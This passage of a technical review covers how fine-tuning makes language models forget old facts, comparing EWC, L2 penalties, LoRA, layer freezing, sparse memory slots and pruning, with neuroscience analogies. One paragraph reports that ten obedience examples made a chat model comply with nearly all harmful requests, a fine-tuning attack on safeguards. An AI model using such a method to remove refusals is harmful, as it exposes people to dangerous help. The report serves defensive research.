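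This protection did not come from keeping change small. In 2011, Tse and colleagues measured the activity of genes linked to changes in connections between neurons. Learning two new pairs in the familiar arena produced far more of this activity in the neocortex than exposure to six new pairs in an unfamiliar arena.

McClelland then returned to the penguin network to see whether it behaved the same way. Focused training was fast and did almost no damage when the new item was a trout, which shared all its properties with a known fish, or a cardinal, which matched a known bird. Training on the penguin under the same settings took many more presentations and did considerable damage.

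In a second simulation, McClelland compared the trout and cardinal with invented items that had impossible combinations of properties, such as being both a plant and a fish. The error in the table is the average gap between the network's output and the right answer on the most important properties. The last row shows the net change in the connections from the items into the network's shared representation, divided by the sum of all the separate changes along the way.

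| | Trout or cardinal | Impossible mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Error before training | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Error after five passes | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Net change as a share of all changes | 93% | 27% |

Nearly every training step moved these connections in the same direction for the items that fitted, but the steps for the impossible mixtures largely cancelled each other out.

In the test most relevant to fine-tuning, McClelland froze every weight in the network except those leading from the new item's own input. No other item uses those weights, so changing them cannot damage old knowledge. Under this constraint, the network learned about the trout, which fitted its existing knowledge, though somewhat slowly. After 20 passes, every output for the trout was closer to right than wrong. The network could not reach that standard for the penguin or the impossible mixtures, which did not fit its knowledge,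 even after 100 passes.

The trout was an easy case, though. It had no properties of its own, so the network only had to learn to group it with the other fish. According to the 2020 analysis, a network can quickly learn the part of a more realistic item that fits distinctions it already makes, but it needs gradual, interleaved training to learn a new distinction. Learning that *The Amber Ferry* is by Vermeer mostly relies on existing distinctions, since the model already knows Vermeer. Learning about an unknown painter with an unusual career would also require new ones.

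*Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* (2026) reports that experiments with people have also found better memory for material that fits a schema, including pairings of faces with places and of objects with scenes. But some of this advantage may come from guessing, since *Flexible updating of dynamic knowledge structures* attributes it both to deeper processing during learning and to more guesses that fit the schema. Someone who guesses this way will often be right about typical facts and wrong about unusual ones, so they can score well on facts that fit the schema without knowing them.

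### Similar names, conflicting answers

The trout resembled the known fish and did almost no damage, while Bergadena and other invented places that resembled real cities did far more damage than random identifiers. The difference is that the trout's properties agreed with those of the known fish. Kaplan and colleagues assigned their invented places to countries at random, so most of the answers disagreed with what one would expect from similar names.

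In the simplified memory used earlier to explain interference, learning that Bergadena is in Greece made it place Milan there too. Suppose Bergadena is in Italy instead, and everything else stays the same, including the overlap of 0.8.

1. The right answer minus the expected one is now $(1, 0) - (0.69, 0.31) = (0.31, -0.31)$, less than half the size of the correction needed for Greece.
2. Milan's scores move by $0.31 \times 0.8 = 0.25$, from 1 and 0 to 1.25 and −0.25. Italy's lead over Greece grows from 1 to 1.5.

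In this memory, a new fact affects an old one more strongly when the two are similar, and it helps if they agree and harms if they conflict. Learning about the penguin fits this pattern. It damaged memories of the birds, which the penguin contradicted, and slightly helped memories of the fish, which it matched. A new fact can also agree with one neighbour and contradict another. Placing Bergadena in Italy would help the memory of Milan but could harm that of Pasadena, which is in the United States.

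Consistency therefore resolves the conflict in principle, but the calculation covers only a memory with two possible answers. A direct test in a language model would assign each invented place to the country whose real cities it most resembles, then compare the damage with the damage from assigning places at random. Even if matching places this way eliminated the damage, a museum could not choose its facts to suit the model. Training only on facts that fit might also teach a model to answer from resemblance, placing every Italian-sounding town in Italy whether or not it has learned where the town is.

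### When storing more makes predictions worse

Replay can harm a learner if the memories contain noise. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) model the brain's two stores as a "notebook", which records experiences exactly, and a "student", which learns from replays of the notebook. A "teacher" stands for the environment and generates each experience as

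$$y = w^{*} \cdot x + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is what the learner observes, $w^{*}$ is the true relationship between $x$ and the outcome $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The student tries to learn $w^{*}$. In the main simulations, the notebook held 100 experiences and the student had 100 inputs.

Without noise, more replay always improved the student's predictions about new cases. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, predictions improved at first and then got worse, because the student began to fit the noise in the stored experiences. When the signal was only a twentieth as strong as the noise, any replay could make predictions worse. Sun and colleagues propose that brains consolidate a memory only as far as this improves generalisation. The rest stays in the hippocampus, so the neocortex never reproduces every experience exactly. A language model without an external collection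 of documents has no such separate store.

This drawback does not apply to every arbitrary detail. Nothing about the name "Paris" implies that it is the capital of France, but the connection is completely reliable, so Sun and colleagues count it as noiseless. By the same reasoning, their theory is no reason to withhold a museum's correct attributions from training, but it is a reason to be careful with mistaken ones, because repeated training would entrench those too.

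The theory could also explain why some human memories seem to depend on the hippocampus permanently. Sun and colleagues call the theory's match with past experiments intriguing but inconclusive, because nobody yet has a good way to measure how predictable a real experience is.

### Sleep and false memories

Consolidation might also produce false memories if it strengthens the general theme of an experience more than the details. Psychologists test this with lists of related words, such as "nurse", "hospital" and "sick". Many people later remember "doctor", which was not on the list. Researchers call this word the lure. If sleep strengthens the theme, people should remember more lures after a night's sleep than after a day awake.

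*When does sleep affect veridical and false memory consolidation?* (Newbury and Monaghan, 2018) combined 13 experiments with a total of 596 participants. The table gives the effect of sleep as Hedges' $g$, the difference between the sleep and wake groups measured in standard deviations. Positive values mean more false memories after sleep. People produce the words themselves in recall tests and judge words shown to them in recognition tests.

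| Experiments | Effect on false memories ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13 | −0.28 to 0.54 |
| Recall tests | 0.61 | 0.02 to 1.19 |
| Recognition tests | −0.15 | −0.63 to 0.33 |
| Lists of 10 words | 0.92 | 0.54 to 1.30 |
| Lists of 12 words | 0.32 | −0.28 to 0.91 |
| Lists of 15 words | −0.50 | −0.82 to −0.17 |

Overall, sleep had no clear effect on false memories. The increase in false memories on recall tests comes from five experiments. One of them, *Interaction of Sleep and Emotional Content on the Production of False Memories* (McKeon, Pace-Schott and Spencer, 2012), found an average of 2.3 false recalls after sleep and 0.8 after a day awake. Newbury and Monaghan suggest that short lists leave the lure only weakly active in memory, so sleep can strengthen it more. But only three experiments used 10-word lists, and Monaghan was an author of two of them. All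 the experiments with 15-word lists used recognition tests, which makes it hard to separate the effect of list length from the effect of test type.

In *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*, Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023) tested whether sleep affects false memory under the conditions that seemed most likely to produce an effect. They fixed their main analyses in advance and used recall tests and 20 lists of only eight words each. The 488 participants took the test either immediately or 12 hours later, after a night's sleep or a day awake.

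After the delay, the sleep group falsely recalled an average of 2.73 of the 20 lures and the wake group 2.51. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how many unrelated wrong words each person wrote down. In a later correction to the report, it was no longer significant even with that adjustment, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion that sleep reliably affects false recall. Sleep's benefit for true memories remained after the correction, with the sleep group correctly recalling an average of 17.3 of the 160 studied words and the wake group 13.4.

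Mak and colleagues also originally reported that sleep reduced unrelated errors. The sleep group wrote an average of 6.8 unrelated wrong words and the wake group 10.1. This difference is weak evidence that consolidation makes people more careful, because people tested in the evening also made more of these errors when there was no delay, 5.6 against 4.7 in the morning. The original analysis still found an additional effect of sleep, but it used a statistical model that assumes the variance equals the mean. In the wake group, the variance was about 186 and the mean about 10, so the model made the result look much more precise than it was. Based on the reported means and standard deviations, the additional effect is at most about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance.

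The effect of sleep on false recall may depend on whether people have already practised recalling the lists. In *Sleep and False Memory Production*, Conte, Malloggi and colleagues (2025) found more false recall after sleep when participants had not taken an immediate test, and less when they had. Only 20 people took the recall version, so this explanation needs a larger study.

Some studies also asked people how sure they were of their answers. *Sleep Loss Produces False Memories* (2008) reports average confidence ratings from a recognition test taken after a night's sleep or a day awake.

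| Word that participants accepted | Confidence after sleep | Confidence after a day awake |
|---|---|---|
| Studied word | 3.22 | 3.21 |
| Lure | 3.33 | 3.26 |
| Unrelated new word | 2.45 | 2.28 |

People were about as confident in false memories of lures as in true memories, and sleep made little difference to their confidence in either. They were less confident when they wrongly accepted unrelated words. Their confidence therefore distinguished words that fitted a list's theme from words that did not, but not the words they had seen from the ones they had only inferred.

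People accepted 88% of lures after staying awake all night, compared with 77% after sleeping. In another experiment, people who had stayed awake accepted 83% with a placebo and 74% with caffeine. That suggests tiredness can cause false memories during the test, without changing what people have stored.

The brain research therefore gives good support to replay and selective protection as ways to keep old memories, but little evidence that either keeps a learner honest. So far as the false-memory results hold, they point towards more errors that fit the theme, and people state those errors with confidence. A language model could have a similar weakness even if a constraint preserved everything it had learned about painters. When asked about an unfamiliar Dutch interior, it might still name Vermeer as confidently as it names the painter of a work it has learned.

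## Limiting which weights move and how far

The research on dendritic spines does not show which of a language model's weights a method should restrict, or how tightly. Some methods treat all weights alike. Others try to find the weights that old knowledge depends on, or the few that must change to store a new fact.

### From a uniform penalty to a selective one

An L2 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$, applies the same strength $\lambda$ to every weight, as if every weight mattered equally to the model's existing knowledge.

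Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, showed the problem with that assumption by training a network to recognise handwritten digits, then training it on the same digits with the pixels shuffled in a fixed way, which required a different solution. With an L2 penalty, the network forgot much less of the old task than it did under ordinary training, but it could not learn the new one properly.

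Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to each weight, with a separate penalty strength for each. A large network can solve a task with many different weight settings, so the new task probably has a solution close to the old task's. EWC looks for it by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data.

1. Split the data into an old part $A$ and a new part $B$. If the parts are independent, Bayes' rule gives
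$$\log p(\theta \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) - \log p(B).$$
2. The term $\log p(B \mid \theta)$ is minus the loss on the new data, and $\log p(B)$ does not depend on the weights. Everything the old data can contribute is therefore in $\log p(\theta \mid A)$.
3. Nobody can compute that term exactly, so approximate it near its peak, the old weights $\theta_A$. The slope at a peak is zero, which leaves a curvature term that grows with the square of the distance from $\theta_A$.
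4. The full curvature has an entry for every pair of weights, or about $2 \times 10^{18}$ entries for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Keep only the entries that pair each weight with itself.
5. Estimate those entries with the Fisher information, which near a minimum of the loss equals the curvature and needs only first derivatives.

The result is a quadratic penalty in which the Fisher information $F_i$ sets the stiffness of each weight:

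$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\, d_i^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[g_i^2\right].$$

Here $d_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved from its old value, $g_i$ is the slope of the log-probability of an answer to an old question with respect to that weight, measured at the old weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the old data. EWC adds the penalty to the loss on the new data. $F_i$ is high if a small change in weight $i$ would noticeably change the model's answer probabilities on the old data.

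Suppose a network has two weights, both at 0, and the new task needs their sum to be 1. The old task depends heavily on one weight ($F = 100$) and barely on the other ($F = 1$). An L2 penalty moves both weights by 0.5, which raises the old loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}(100 \times 0.25 + 1 \times 0.25) \approx 12.6$. EWC moves the important weight by about 0.01 and the other by 0.99, which fits the new task equally well but raises the old loss by only about 0.5.

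The digit experiments were consistent with this. With EWC, the network learned the new task well without forgetting the old one. It could also learn a long sequence of shuffled tasks, and its errors grew only modestly.

### The missing pre-training data

EWC needs old data to compute $F_i$. For a language model, the old data is the pre-training text, which developers often do not release and is too large to process in full, so researchers use a substitute. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) uses MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on many academic subjects. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the Fisher information over a reference distribution that represents the abilities to be kept, but uses the result to choose training documents, not to restrain weights.

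A stand-in dataset protects only the weights it exercises. If a museum estimated $F_i$ from questions about famous paintings, it would have no reason to expect the estimate to protect the model's knowledge of chemistry.

Facts that the model knows very well also produce small Fisher values. When researchers estimate $F_i$ from the correct answers, each example contributes in proportion to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This factor is 0.0001 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.16 at $p = 0.6$, which is 1,600 times as large. Small Fisher values are reasonable for tiny weight changes, since a confident answer can withstand them. Over a long training run, however, the penalty may constrain the weights behind well-known facts too weakly.

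### Weight decay and low-rank updates

Weight decay is a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\, g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the direction in which training would otherwise move the weights. It resembles an L2 penalty, but it pulls the weights towards zero and not towards their pre-trained values. It can protect old facts only if keeping weights small happens to limit the damage, and a strong pull towards zero would itself erase what the model learned in pre-training.

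LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) writes it as

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},$$

where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers in place of 4.2 million. Developers use LoRA mainly because it is cheap. It was not designed to protect knowledge, although Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dan Biderman and others that found it forgets less than full fine-tuning and also learns less.

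LoRA limits the rank of a weight change but not its size. In the simplified memory used earlier to explain interference, the single step that moved Milan to Greece was a rank-one change, so even the most restricted LoRA update, with $r = 1$, could have made it. A low rank limits how many independent changes training can make to a matrix, which may matter more when there are many new facts.

### The methods compared on the same facts

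Kaplan and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen 2.5-1.5B. In each run, they trained the model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, until learning levelled off. The table gives percentage accuracy on known facts left out of training and on the new facts, which were tested with the training questions. Accuracy on the known facts peaked at about 93% early in training.

| Method | Old facts | New facts |
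|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay, best strength | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| L2 penalty towards an earlier copy | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC, best balance | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| EWC, much stronger | 86.9 | 44.4 |

At nearly the same level of learning, the L2 penalty, EWC and LoRA kept 3 to 5 points more of the old facts than ordinary fine-tuning did. That gain is at most about a third of the 15 points lost since the peak. A penalty on the model's outputs, covered in the next section, kept 90.8% of them.

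The order of the three methods is less certain. The test split contains at most about 1,650 suitable questions, so sampling error alone is about one point. Kaplan and colleagues also tried several strengths of EWC but set the strength of the L2 penalty to match that of the output penalty.

The stronger EWC setting is the clearest case of protecting old facts by blocking the learning of new ones. Compared with the balanced setting, it raised accuracy on old facts by 4.3 points and lowered accuracy on new facts by 50.4 points. The L2 penalty showed the same trade-off in the experiment with 10,000 name-like invented places. At the matched strength, accuracy on old facts still fell by about 10 points, and stronger penalties reduced that drop only by impairing learning.

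Weight decay helped little at any strength. The best setting was 50, which is 500 times the 0.1 that Lin and colleagues used in their ordinary fine-tuning, and at 100 training failed.

LoRA kept 83.4% of old facts at rank 64 and 81.4% at rank 16, the only two ranks tested. If a low rank protected old facts, rank 16 should have kept more. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that a low rank does not prevent interference. The adapters also had room for all 8,000 new facts, though how many more they could hold is a separate question. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) points out that an adapter acts on the output through a frozen network, which limits what a given update can change.

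### Why the selective penalty did little better than the uniform one

EWC finished less than two points ahead of the L2 penalty, even though the comparison should have favored it. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the Fisher information from known facts of the same four kinds as the test facts, so these stand-in facts were about as close to the protected knowledge as possible.

They argue that weight penalties are weak because limiting the size of a change ignores whether the new subject resembles an old one. This fits the L2 penalty better than EWC, which depends on old data. A more specific explanation for EWC's weakness is that its derivation discards the interactions between weights.

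Suppose an old fact depends on the sum of two weights. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the fact intact, but raising both by 1 changes the sum by 2. EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, and equally strongly in this case, so both changes get the same penalty even though only the second is harmful.

A language model's keys for places probably create many such cases. If hundreds of weights each contribute a little to the fact that Milan is in Italy, their Fisher values will be similar, and EWC will act much like an L2 penalty, even though the fact depends on the combined direction of the change. This explanation is untested here, but researchers could check it by comparing the Fisher values of individual weights or by using a version of EWC that keeps some of the pairs.

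It would also explain why EWC worked on shuffled digits. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how much two tasks relied on the same weights. Very similar tasks shared weights throughout the network, while tasks that differed more used more separate weights in the early layers. EWC could then limit changes to the weights that mattered for the old task and use others to learn the new one. For a model that already knows where Milan is, learning where Bergadena is resembles the case of two similar tasks.

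### Freezing parts of the network

Freezing a weight is the strictest constraint. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward parts to stored facts, so Kaplan and colleagues trained different parts of the model while freezing the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent.

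| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Old facts left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, query matrix only | 0.6 | 91.2 | 90.1 |
| Attention, key matrix only | 0.6 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
| Attention, value matrix only | 0.5 | 92.0 | 90.1 |
| Attention, output matrix only | 0.6 | 94.1 | 92.5 |
| All attention | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward, "down" matrix only | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
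| Feed-forward, "gate" and "up" matrices only | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| All feed-forward | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Everything | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |

Training the attention weights alone kept 93.1% of the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. Training the feed-forward weights alone led to almost the same amount of learning and forgetting as training everything.

The number of trainable weights does not explain this. LoRA trained far fewer weights than the attention parts contain, yet it learned 95% of the new facts. But LoRA also changed the feed-forward parts, so where training can make changes seems to matter more than how many weights it trains.

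The stronger EWC setting preserved old facts little better than one would expect from any method that learned as few new ones. A straight line from the attention-only result (1.0% of new facts learned, 93.1% of old ones kept) to full training (94.6% and 78.0%) passes within about a percentage point of both partial feed-forward results. At the 44.4% of new facts that the stronger EWC setting learned, the line gives 86.1% of old facts kept, and EWC kept 86.9%. A direct test would stop an ordinary run once it had learned 44.4% of the new facts, but Kaplan and colleagues do not report this comparison.

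The paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether training the whole attention block reduces forgetting. One passage calls this "insufficient" and states that only training a single attention matrix works. But in the paper's own table, training the whole block preserved more old facts than training any single matrix. The discussion beside the table also treats training the whole block as effective, so the table is more reliable than the passage.

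Training the query matrices or the value matrices is an exception to the same discussion's claim that accuracy on old facts always falls as the model learns more new ones. In both runs, the model learned almost no new facts, yet it kept fewer old facts than a model that had learned 8.6% of the new ones. Accuracy on the known training facts was also lowest in these two runs, so the models had probably not fully learned the question format. After constrained training, a model may therefore get some answers wrong because it hasn't learned the task, rather than because it has forgotten the facts.

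Freezing everything but attention makes sense when a developer wants to teach a style but no new facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested this on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. On a test of only 229 questions, accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak under ordinary training and 0.9 points when they trained attention alone. The loss in response quality was small. A judge model preferred the attention-only model's responses to the reference responses 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% after ordinary training and 38.8% before any training on these examples. Training only on known facts worked better than freezing, keeping 95.8% of old facts in the main experiment, but it requires sorting the data first.

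In Kaplan and colleagues' feed-forward experiment, freezing the attention weights did not protect old facts, whereas Dang and colleagues found that penalizing changes in the attention layers' outputs did. These results can both hold because an attention layer's output also depends on its input, which changes when feed-forward layers lower in the network are trained. The penalty limits changes in the output whatever their cause, including those that freezing the attention weights doesn't prevent.

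### Facts that survive but become hard to reach

A different kind of freezing still let the model learn. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps.

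To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers took copies of the model at various points in training, briefly retrained each one on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained no facts about the other half, so a model that had lost those facts could not have recovered them this way. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for copies from the end of training.

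Zheng and colleagues conclude that most of the forgetting was "spurious". They argue that performance depends on stored knowledge and on task alignment, the model's ability to apply that knowledge to a task, and that fine-tuning had damaged the alignment. The recovery test is strong evidence that the facts survived. The term "task alignment" is less convincing, because the old and new questions asked for the same six details in the same form, and the model answered the new ones almost perfectly. It could still do the task but could no longer retrieve the stored facts when given the old names.

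Their weight measurements pointed to the lowest layers, including the input embeddings (the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network), so they froze these layers and compared the result with other methods. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Original people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| EWC | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| EWC, ten times stronger | 9.3 | 94.4 |
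| Bottom 8 layers frozen | 39.7 | 99.9 |
| Bottom 7 layers frozen, stopped early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing the bottom layers raised accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%. The model still learned the new facts just as well, so freezing did not work by blocking them. Stopping early contributed only a few points, and it could not have prevented the damage in the ordinary run, where accuracy had already collapsed after 150 steps.

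This fits the evidence that keys move during fine-tuning. The bottom layers begin turning a name into a key, and freezing them stops training from altering that part. The key can still shift in higher layers, which may be one reason the model still lost more than half of the old answers. Replay did much better, as it did for the network that learned about penguins, but it requires keeping old data.

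EWC failed here too, even though the researchers had the old data, so a lack of pre-training text cannot be the only reason it fails. Zheng and colleagues found that EWC's Fisher values did not identify the bottom layers as important.

On more realistic facts, freezing helped only when few layers were frozen. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 facts in ten batches, then tested it on all of them. Freezing the bottom two layers after the first batch raised accuracy from 62.5% to 70.7% on the trained questions and from 58.2% to 68.6% on paraphrases. With three layers frozen, accuracy fell to 56.3% and 42.0%, below ordinary fine-tuning. These averages combine old and new batches, so they do not show how much of the drop came from poorer learning. But the larger drop on paraphrases suggests that a constraint can leave a model with facts it can't use in other wordings.

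Freezing six layers was most effective when the training data taught something undesirable. Ten examples of unconditional obedience made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with 99.8% of harmful requests. With the bottom six layers frozen, it complied with 1.2%. Freezing may well have worked by blocking learning, since the examples taught the model to comply, but in this case blocking learning is desirable. The model's ability to refuse also survived ordinary training on the harmful examples in some form, since ten examples of refusing then restored its refusals almost completely.

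### Writing to a few memory slots

The methods described so far start from the old knowledge or from a part of the network. In sparse memory fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues start from the new fact and look for the few weights needed to store it. The method requires a model with a memory layer, which works like a lookup table and replaces one of the feed-forward layers.

1. The layer turns the current activations into a query vector.
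2. It compares the query with the keys of a million memory slots and picks the 32 best matches. Four sets of queries do this in parallel.
3. It adds up the values stored in those slots, giving better matches more weight, and passes the result on.

A batch of training text can still read thousands of slots, and many of those serve general purposes such as grammar. Training all of them causes forgetting. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words typical of one document. The score of slot $i$ is

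$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1},$$

where $c(i)$ is how often the current batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $n_i$ is how many of them read the slot at least once. The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, which stand in for pre-training. Training changes only the values of the top-ranked slots and freezes the rest of the model.

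For example, suppose a batch about *The Amber Ferry* makes 10,000 reads. One slot accounts for 100 of them, but 999 of the 1,000 background batches read it too, so its score is $0.01 \times \log(1001/1000)$, or about 0.00001. Another slot accounts for only 20 reads, but just four background batches read it, so its score is $0.002 \times \log(1001/5)$, or about 0.011. The second slot ranks far higher, so training writes the new fact there and leaves the general-purpose slot unchanged.

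The researchers taught 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to models with 1.3 billion weights. They rewrote each question as a statement, trained the models on paraphrases of it, and then tested them on the original question. To measure forgetting, they used NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. Scores on NaturalQuestions fell by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning. The models trained with the sparse method learned at least as much as the others.

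These are relative drops from a low starting point. In the runs whose settings were too weak to change anything, the NaturalQuestions score was about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. An 89% drop is a loss of about 0.12, and the 11% drop is a loss of about 0.02 or less. The test also includes questions the models could never answer, so it measures general question answering and not only facts they already knew.

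The comparison is otherwise fair. Lin and colleagues varied the main settings of every method and compared how much each model had learned with how much it had forgotten. The sparse method forgot less at every level of learning that the others reached. Lin and colleagues trained it with plain gradient descent and the others with AdamW, because each method did best that way. When every method used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less.

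The memory architecture does not protect old knowledge by itself. The model forgot far more when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights. It also forgot more when they chose slots by how often the batch read them, without the background comparison. The protection therefore seems to come from selecting slots specific to the new fact. A fact's paraphrases and its test question typically had only 100 to 500 slots in common, and training 25 slots per batch was enough for some facts.

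This is what one would hope for if interference is the problem, because a new fact goes into slots that old facts rarely use. Similarly, the frozen network in McClelland's simulation could learn about the trout through connections no other animal used. But the method only works this way if the model looks up different things in different slots. It might look up Bergadena in many of the same slots as Milan, and the TF-IDF rule would treat a slot for Italian cities as specific if few background batches mentioned Italian cities. Testing the method on invented places whose names resemble real ones would show whether it protects closely related facts as well as it protects general knowledge.

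### Attempts to repeat the result

Most models have no memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tried adding them to an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which is about a third the size of Lin and colleagues' model. They replaced three feed-forward parts with memory layers and trained those layers on general conversations to repair the damage caused by the replacement. The model then learned TriviaQA questions quickly and forgot less than under full fine-tuning. However, full fine-tuning learned little in the same number of steps, so the two methods were not compared at equal levels of learning.

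The group's later study had less favourable results. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 60,000 medical exam questions, tested it on new ones, and used TriviaQA to measure forgetting. Replacing feed-forward parts with memory layers lowered the TriviaQA score by 5 to 8 points, so they also tried adding memory layers alongside those parts. The table shows accuracy in percent for this second design. "KL" is an alternative ranking rule that compares how often the model reads each slot on the batch and on the background text.

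| Method | Medical questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4 | 25.6 |
| Sparse, TF-IDF rule | 34.6 | 25.5 |
| Sparse, KL rule | 36.9 | 25.2 |
| Sparse, KL rule, adjustable memory strength | 37.8 | 22.3 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 |

Forgetting was again low, but learning was not equal this time. Among the models that learned a substantial amount, the one that forgot least gained 2.5 points on the medical questions, about half as much as with LoRA or full fine-tuning. With the TF-IDF rule that Lin and colleagues used, the model learned almost nothing unless training could also adjust how strongly the memory layers affected the output.

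The sparse models also forgot more as they learned more. Their TriviaQA loss was 0.4 points at a medical gain of 2.5 points, and 3.3 points at a gain of 3.4. A LoRA run stopped at a gain of 2.5 points might have forgotten little too, but Gupta and colleagues do not report one. Their results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from selective writing and how much from learning less.

This is not a close replication, because the model is smaller, its memory layers were added after pre-training, and exam questions require more than recalling single facts. Lin and colleagues' model had a million memory slots from the start, while this one had about 16,000 in each of three layers. The original result may depend on a large memory that pre-training has already organised. Until someone repeats it in a larger model that has such a memory from the start of pre-training, it remains promising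 evidence from one group.

### Discarding the largest changes

Another option is to train without any constraint and remove part of the change afterwards. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, found one way to do this while studying what they call priming. They taught models one strange text at a time from a collection of 1,320. After learning a text in which vermilion is the colour of joy, a model also began to describe polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

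Priming here is the average ratio of a keyword's probability after training to its probability before, across unrelated prompts on the same theme. If training raises the probability of "vermilion" as the colour of sand from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio for that prompt is 100. Memorisation is the same ratio, measured on the text the model was taught.

Other research had found that the largest weight changes carry most of what a model learns, and keeping only the top 15% did preserve memorisation. It preserved priming too. The researchers then did the reverse. They trained as usual, removed the largest 8% of the changes, and kept the rest:

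$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{before}} + m \odot (\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}),$$

where $m$ is 0 for the weights that changed most and 1 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. In PaLM 2, priming fell by a median of 96% while memorisation stayed largely intact. The model's ability to predict ordinary Wikipedia text did not suffer. Removing 4% had only a mild effect. Gemma and Llama models gave similar results with the 8% cut.

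The researchers do not know why this works. A model may store a new text redundantly, so that the many small changes are enough to reproduce it and the largest ones mainly make the keyword more likely everywhere. An L2 penalty also penalizes large changes most, yet it did little to preserve old facts in Kaplan and colleagues' comparison. Timing may explain the difference, because a penalty applied during training lets the other weights adapt to produce the same output in another way.

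Priming was strongest for surprising texts and rare when the model had already given the keyword a probability above about 0.001 in its new context. When the researchers rewrote the most disruptive texts to lead up to the keyword more gradually, priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. Changing the data can therefore provide some of the benefit of constraining the weights.

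Priming is related to factual forgetting but differs from it. A model can give "vermilion" a hundred times its old probability and still answer correctly that sand is usually tan. The experiments also trained models on only one or two texts at a time, and the memorisation score used the original wording. Removing the largest 8% of the changes from a model trained on Kaplan and colleagues' 8,000 new facts would take little work and would test whether the method protects old answers and whether the new facts survive in a form the model can use.

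## Holding the model's outputs in place: self-distillation

Two equally large changes to a model's weights can affect its answers very differently. Self-distillation trains a model to match the outputs of a copy of itself, without limiting how far the weights move. The copy can be a fixed earlier version of the model, which keeps the outputs close to where they were. Researchers can also give the copy extra information, such as the right answer, so that matching it moves the model's outputs towards something new. Both forms can preserve old abilities, but they probably affect a model's confidence in different ways.

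### A frozen copy as the reference

*Learning without Forgetting* (2016), by Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem, introduced the frozen-copy form for image recognition. Suppose a network can recognise types of room and has to learn species of bird, but nobody has kept the room photographs. The method runs the old network on every bird photograph and records the probability it gives to each type of room. It then trains the network on the bird labels, with a penalty for departing from the recorded probabilities. Increasing the weight on the penalty favours the old task over the new one.

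*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that self-distillation works best when the new task resembles the old one, because the new images may otherwise be a poor sample of the old task. This limitation matters less for facts if interference causes the forgetting, because the old facts most at risk are then the ones that resemble the new ones.

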